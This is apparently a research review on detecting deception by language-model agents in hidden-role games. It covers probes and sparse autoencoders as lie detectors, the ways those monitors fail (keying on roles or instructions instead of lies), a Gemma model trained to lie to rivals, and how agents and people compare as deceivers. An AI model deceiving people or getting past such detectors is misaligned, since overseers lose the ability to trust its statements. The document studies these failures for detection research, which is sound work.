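The probe would give this text a 65 percent probability of being dishonest. Training chooses the weights that best separate labelled examples.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model, using the 5,120 activations at the twentieth of its 40 layers. They trained some probes on correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, and others on text that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. None of this training data came from the game. They also trained a probe on the game itself, to estimate how well a probe could do with directly relevant examples.

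GPT-4o-mini scored each game step for lying and for deception after seeing the player's role, memory, thoughts and action. Lying meant stating something false, while deception covered any attempt to mislead, including through actions. The best-known result comes from a probe trained on contrasting honest and dishonest text. The chance that it scored a random positive example above a random negative one was 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. Probes trained on data from outside the game transferred very well, though a gap remained between them and the probe trained on the game itself.

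### Lying, role or being told to pretend

These scores would be less impressive if the probe were only detecting impostors rather than deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that the deception label was very strongly correlated with the impostor role, and 77 percent of the actions were not speech. The impostor's prompt also states its role, so a probe could detect the role from the activations whatever the agent was saying.

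Even the score for lying could come from recognising the role. Suppose that a probe ranks every step by an impostor above every step by a crewmate but otherwise knows nothing. If crewmates never lie, and impostors take 12 percent of the honest steps, its ranking score for lying will be

0.88 · 1 + 0.12 · 0.5 = 0.94.

The 12 percent is invented, but the example shows that a high score doesn't require the ability to tell an impostor's lies from its true statements. A fairer test would compare only impostors' true and false statements. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso warn that their methods might work for uninteresting reasons, such as picking up words associated with each role. They also found that the probe reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

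They had a similar result with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into components that researchers can describe in words. A component described as promoting honesty had a ranking score of 0.967 for telling impostors from crewmates. Another, described as contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness, scored 0.182, so it ranked the players mostly backwards. The researchers could not make the impostors honest by adjusting the most promising components in Llama 3.3 70B. Small changes left the impostors playing as before, and larger ones made them produce nonsense.

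Probes can also learn to recognise an instruction to be dishonest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the usual training method. Researchers put the same factual statement after an honest prompt and after a dishonest one, and train the probe to predict which prompt preceded it. They leave out the end of the statement so that the probe can't use its truth. For example, the probe may see "The blue whale is the" but not "largest". They hope the probe will learn the model's intent, but the training label records only the instruction.

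Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested whether such probes work when the model has not lied. In one check, he inserted answers that made no true or false claim about the question, and the probes still identified which instruction the model had received. Identifying the instruction is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects lies.

His main experiment shows how an apparently sensible probe for truth can fail. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer will get the truth backwards.

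A version of Gemma-2-9B learned from reward to lie to every rival, but the truth was still recoverable from its activations. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had a ranking score of 1.000 for the truth. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, so a low score from one probe does not show that the model has hidden or erased the truth. The first probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the difference. Its success does not prove that the model was using the truth when it lied, because the probe might have read a leftover copy of the value in the prompt. The same caution applies to impostors, whose prompts contain their roles.

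### Separating falsehood from the persona

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closer to the comparison that the Among Us probes need. They asked three language models factual questions under ordinary prompts and under prompts for 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant.

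On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest had a ranking score of 0.862 when true answers followed the ordinary prompt and false answers followed the character's prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the same character's prompt, the score fell to 0.438, slightly worse than chance. The probe had apparently relied on differences that came from the prompts. In an Among Us study, it could likewise separate impostors from crewmates without separating lies from truths.

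In another test, the researchers told the model to put its answer in square brackets. They gave it a correct answer that broke this instruction by using round brackets and an incorrect answer that followed it. Eight of the nine earlier probes they tabulated scored below chance, so those eight tended to rate answers that followed the instruction as more truthful.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe partly on questions whose prompts demanded wrong answers. It scored 0.976 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. The earlier probes' failure was therefore avoidable, and the choice of training examples mattered a great deal. However, the researchers designed the new examples to remove the confusions they had identified, and they expect others remain.

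### The role-play objection

Smith and colleagues argue that better probes will not solve the problem unless researchers also have better labels. They focus on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example correctly, a researcher must know both what the model believed and why it acted.

They illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Watching how it responds to a sceptical owner would help separate these explanations. An experimenter could run a similar test in Among Us by letting a crewmate see the impostor leave the scene of a killing. An impostor that changes its alibi only when it knows about the witness is responding to what others believe, which a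 fixed habit of denial cannot explain.

Role-play makes intent harder to judge. In one benchmark prompt, a model plays a Secret Service agent guarding an underground facility who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its answer with "I snap to attention" and described the agent's posture before assuring the President that the documents were secure. The benchmark would label this dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect Gemini was writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

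A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim, but it almost always abandoned the characters in the benchmark when told that it could stop role-playing. If Gemini believed that it was Qwen, its false statements about its identity were mistakes rather than lies.

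The role-play objection also applies to hidden-role games, because every prompted impostor is playing an assigned role. But the other players in Among Us do not know who the impostor is, whereas an actor's audience knows that the lines are fiction. An impostor's alibi can therefore change the other players' beliefs and votes, even if it deceives no person. This makes the objection weak against the claim that agents deceive one another within a game. It is much stronger against using impostors to test a detector for models that deceive their users, because the detector may have learned to recognise role-play instead of deception.

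Games also provide evidence of a model's beliefs through its actions, an advantage that Smith and colleagues look for in other settings. In ordinary conversation, a model's words are usually the only such evidence. An impostor also moves and kills, so if it kills Ivan and then denies having seen him, its actions contradict its claim.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) offers a partial answer to its title question. The researchers had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used probes to measure how strongly the models represented statements as true. Prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on these measurements. Even after the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character, false beliefs typical of the period moved only 0.05 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. When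 challenged, the model defended such claims only 14 percent of the time. Training that made the model broadly malicious moved false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities further, by 0.28.

Role-playing models seem to keep track of the ordinary facts. This is evidence that they know their false statements are false, but it does not establish that they intend to deceive, since an actor also knows when a line is false. The probes may also have measured how plausible a statement sounded in context rather than whether the model believed it, and they were applied to statements in the user's message, not to lies the model had produced itself.

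### Detecting statements a model believes false

One reply to Smith and colleagues is to ignore intent and look only for statements the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce in experiments, and a detector for them could catch many deceptive answers without explaining why the model gave them. Smith and colleagues consider this promising, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still know that it is blue, might have come to believe that it is green, or might repeat the sentence by habit.

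Cooney and colleagues adopted the narrower aim and tried to meet this requirement with their 13 trained models. They kept only answers where the private reasoning showed the hidden belief, and they also checked some of the models on new tasks. They then tested four detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, with chance at 0.50.

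| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language model reading the private reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The first three detectors did much worse on the trained models than on prompted lies by the same base models, partly because of where they drew the line between lies and honest answers. The instruction-based probe's verdicts on the trained models were almost useless, but its ranking score was still 0.75, so its scores contained some information. The language model that read the reasoning did best, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected the lies by checking that the reasoning revealed them.

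*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could often distinguish a lie by one model from an identically worded honest statement by another.

Even a perfect detector of statements the speaker believes are false would miss much of the deception in hidden-role games. It would miss true statements chosen to mislead, such as Harper's accusation of Alex in Blood on the Clocktower, and most of what Milkowski and Weninger coded as deception in Among Us, which was vague rather than false.

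## How the agents compare with human players

People cannot read one another's activations. They have to judge honesty from words and behaviour, and they do this only slightly better than chance.

### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. On average they were right 54 percent of the time. They recognised 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

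Such weak judgments add little to what a Mafia player already knows. Suppose that two of seven players are mafia and that everybody claims to be a citizen. A listener with these error rates would suspect 47 percent of the false claims and 39 percent of the true ones. A player the listener suspects would have a 33 percent chance of being mafia, compared with 29 percent for a player picked at random.

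In most of these experiments, half the messages were lies, but lies are much rarer in ordinary life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) therefore reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data. If one message in ten were a lie and the error rates stayed the same, only 12 percent of the messages people judged to be lies would actually be lies.

The result also depends on who is lying. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, judges were right 55.7 percent of the time. The test reliably distinguished speakers who were easy to read from those who were not, but it did not reliably distinguish good judges from bad ones. A comparison between people and machines therefore needs a variety of liars on both sides, which an experiment with only one language model does not have.

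The communication researcher Timothy Levine uses truth-default theory to explain why people tend to believe others. People presume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Most communication is honest, so the presumption saves effort and is usually right, but it leaves people vulnerable to an occasional lie. In a rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, people weigh whatever information they have, roughly according to Bayes' rule. Levine and Street note in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories propose very different mechanisms but often predict the same behaviour.

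Under both theories, Mafia players have reason to be suspicious, since they know from the rules that somebody is lying. But suspicion alone may not make them more accurate. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes an earlier replication study in which more trusting people believed more statements but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths. The paper's own research found no evidence of any link between trust and judgments of truth.

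### Records of human games

Researchers can rarely record serious lies as they happen, and staging them can be unethical. *Development of a Chinese werewolf deception database* gives this as a reason to use games. Court hearings are one alternative, but researchers who collected 3,015 statements from Italian courts could not classify 868 of them as honest or false. In Werewolf, every player has a role label. The database treats werewolves as liars and everyone else as truth-tellers, so it has the usual weakness of role labels.

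Other collections contain written conversations. Cui and colleagues mention the Mafiascum corpus of human Mafia games, which de Ruiter and Kachergis published in 2018, and a 2015 study by Niculae and co-authors of the conversations that precede betrayals in Diplomacy. Unlike a role label, a betrayal marks a particular moment, so researchers can examine what led up to it. The Diplomacy messages that Peskov and co-authors published in 2020 are more informative still, because the senders labelled their own lies.

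In 2024, Yoo and Kim had several language models read transcripts of human Mafia games and guess who the mafia were. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) reports that a language model did this significantly better than chance and improved as it read more of the game. They then used the same idea to test whether agents hide better than people.

### Whether GPT-4o hides better than people

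Kao and colleagues ran 35 games, each among ten copies of GPT-4o, with two copies playing as mafia. The agents chose when to speak, using a version of the two-step design from *Time to Talk*. The researchers compared these games with 28 human games from a collection that Ibraheem and colleagues had made with 460 people recruited online.

GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, served as the detector. It read each transcript up to a certain day, without the roles of eliminated players, and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one of the two suspects was mafia.

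| Transcript up to | Agents' games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (35 games) | 46% (28 games) |
| Day 2 | 51% (35) | 57% (28) |
| Day 3 | 69% (32) | 74% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (9) | 63% (8) |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The detector named both mafia in 8 percent of the agents' transcripts and 13 percent of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people regardless of the day. Their figures for the fourth day, which cover only 17 games, show the opposite.

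The overall gap is also too small to support the conclusion. The human games had slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier and accounts for 2.5 of the 6.4 percentage points. Even if every transcript came from a different game, chance could easily produce the whole gap. Most games appear in the totals three or four times, once for each day, so the 198 transcripts are weaker evidence than 198 separate games would be.

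The agents' games also contained far more text, averaging about 29,500 words, compared with about 430 in the human games. The agents wrote some 9,300 words in each two-and-a-half-minute day, far more than people could have read in that time. Kao and colleagues doubt that the length overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But each extra day also adds votes and deaths, which can help identify the mafia however much the players write.

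The agents' mafia may have been hard to find because the players all sounded alike. All ten were copies of GPT-4o, whereas human players differ in how they write and how well they lie. In one game the detector accused a bystander named Ronny, partly because he had tried to turn suspicion on others. Kao and colleagues attribute this mistake to the mafia's skill, but it is equally good evidence that an innocent agent can look guilty. The detector also cited the votes against Ronny, so the other bystanders' poor judgment may have misled it.

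A detector could also miss signs of lying that are peculiar to machines. The LLM judges in Cui and colleagues' study had seen labelled examples by the same model, but GPT-4-Turbo had seen none. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), which reviews tests of language models as lie detectors, describes work by Miah and colleagues in which models did better when the prompt included labelled lies and truths.

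An experiment could avoid most of these problems by having people and agents play mafia in the same games, with the same message limits and listeners.

### Newer systems against human liars

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer agent, GRAIL, which plays for the good side in Avalon and identified human deceivers during live play. GRAIL uses a separate program for most of the reasoning about roles. If two of five players are evil, and a mission by Alice and Bob fails and then one by Carol and Dave also fails, each pair must contain an evil player, so the fifth player, Eve, is good. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to work this out.

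GRAIL's program uses the teams, votes and mission results to calculate how likely each player is to be evil, based on patterns learned from more than 100,000 games. A language model reads the conversation and outputs only whether suspicion of a player should rise, fall or stay the same. GRAIL then approves a team if every member is more likely to be good than evil.

In the experiment, two people played the evil side against one person and three agents. The participants did not know that any of the players were machines. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, a difference just short of statistical significance. No games had an all-human good side, so the results do not show whether people would have won less often. However, GRAIL voted on proposed teams significantly more accurately than the human players did.

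Rahimirad and colleagues infer that people deceive better than language models, the opposite of Kao and colleagues' conclusion. GRAIL's confidence about the roles of evil language models became very high late in the game, but its confidence about evil human players remained lower. GRAIL relies mainly on moves, while Kao's detector used long conversations, so each may have caught a different kind of mistake. Rahimirad and colleagues also caution that differences between the prompts for good and evil agents make direct comparison difficult.

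Identifying a liar helps only if the other players believe the accusation. GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively, and people can be slow to accept a machine's accusation even when the machine is usually right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI lie detector had a ranking score of 0.90 by itself, while people who saw its judgments before making their own scored 0.76.

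The most elaborate bluffs by recent models do not show how the models compare with human players. They come from Patel's games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which GPT-6 Astra deceived only other language models.

### Who won when people and agents played together

Agents trained on expert play can compete with experienced people. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first taught a language model to imitate 17 skilled Werewolf players, who had written down the reasons for their decisions in 331 games. They then trained it on games it played with various other models, rewarding individual speeches, votes and night actions instead of only wins.

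Teams made up of copies of the agent played against teams of experienced people. The 14 people who took part had each played more than 1,000 games. The agents won 5 of 10 games as villagers and 7 of 10 as werewolves. In another 30 games with mixed teams, the agent won 62 percent and the average person 54 percent. These samples are too small to show that the agent was better, but it clearly played at a similar level.

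People also did reasonably well in games with ordinary language models. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one person joined seven models in each game of Werewolf. The person's side won 7 of 10 games when the person was good and 8 of 10 when the person was a werewolf. In matching games without a person, the good side won 18 of 20 and the werewolves won 9 of 20. People seem to have been better werewolves than the models they replaced, but ten games are too few to rule out luck, and each human werewolf had a model as a partner.

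An earlier study, *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024), found no significant advantage for people when 13 of them took turns playing with eight agents. Werewolves won less often in these games than in games with only agents, apparently because the agents playing werewolves gave themselves away.

In *MultiMind* (2025), eight volunteers each played ten games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf with four agents drawn from five designs. The MultiMind agent, which estimates what other players believe about it, received the fewest votes from people and won most often. Fewer votes suggest that people suspected it less, but the total combines games in which it escaped notice as a werewolf with games in which it earned trust as a villager.

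Rahimirad and colleagues asked about confidence more directly. Participants rated GRAIL's suggestions as more helpful than those of o4-mini or of human players on the good side. However, only evil opponents rated those human players, and they may have judged them differently than teammates would.

### Whether people recognised the machines

Ye and colleagues asked their human players to decide whether each other participant was a person or a machine.

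| Agent | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6% |
| Language model guided by a separately trained decision policy | 76.1% |
| Model trained to imitate experts | 53.0% |
| Same model after further training on games | 48.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from imitating human players, and later training added little. Players could recognize GPT-4o as a machine by how it spoke and voted. A score near 50 percent suggests that people were guessing about the trained agents. However, Ye and colleagues do not report how often players mistook one another for machines, so it is unclear whether the agents seemed as human as people did.

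Training for better play does not necessarily make an agent seem human. Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate complete Werewolf games from 1 to 5 without knowing which involved trained agents. After training, the average strategy score rose from 1.21 to 2.38, but the average score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, an increase that could be due to chance. The trained agents still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as human, but a passage on overlap between the "scalable evaluator" and the opponent Qwen3.7-Plus suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings.

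People who know that machines are present can look for them deliberately. *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which middle-school students did this. Three students at a time chatted under code names with three AI doubles, each imitating one of the students. The students had 100 seconds to talk before each vote and won by voting out all the doubles.

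On the first day, 79.3 percent of the students' votes were for machines. The figure is high partly because a student choosing at random among the other five players would pick a machine 60 percent of the time, and partly because students could easily recognise the double that claimed to be them. Agreeing on a target was harder, since eliminating anyone required a majority.

Before playing again, the students told the researchers about their slang and interests, which made the doubles measurably more like the students. Even so, the students' accuracy rose to 86.7 percent. In a simple comparison of the two days, the rise could have been due to chance, but it was clear in a regression that controlled for the round and the number of remaining players.

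The students' tactics changed more. Messages that tested what a machine could not know rose from 3 to 15 percent of the total, and messages coordinating votes rose from 13 to 24 percent. One student asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" The student also asked how many people were in the chat, and a double answered six, although only three of the players were human. The students were using facts that they shared and the hidden side lacked, rather than reading signs of deceit, much as loyal players do with different role cards in Carminati and colleagues' example.

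### What the games leave out of ordinary trust

Players in a hidden-role game are told that some of them will lie, which doesn't happen in ordinary conversation. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the website IAI, Levine imagines a world in which people could not presume honesty. They would have to check every piece of information and would get little else done. Hidden-role games resemble that world on a small scale. A werewolf has to overcome existing suspicion, while an ordinary liar can rely on a listener who doesn't think to check. Success at lying in one setting is therefore a poor guide to success in the other.

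The players have also agreed to be deceived. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* reports a 2023 experiment with 160 people, whose consent form warned that the agents might be dishonest. Participants earned $10 an hour, and believing a werewolf could make them lose a game but not their savings or a friendship. If more had been at stake, they might have checked claims more carefully or been more reluctant to lie.

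Knowing that a partner is a machine can change how people treat it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people responded less favourably to a language model in all five economic games, even if they had used ChatGPT before. GRAIL's teammates did not know what it was, and they might have thought less of its suggestions if they had.

Random roles also remove judgments of character, which are part of ordinary trust. Someone who lies as a werewolf is playing properly, so her friends have little reason to doubt her the next day. If she lied to them about money, they would learn something about her character and might stop lending to her.
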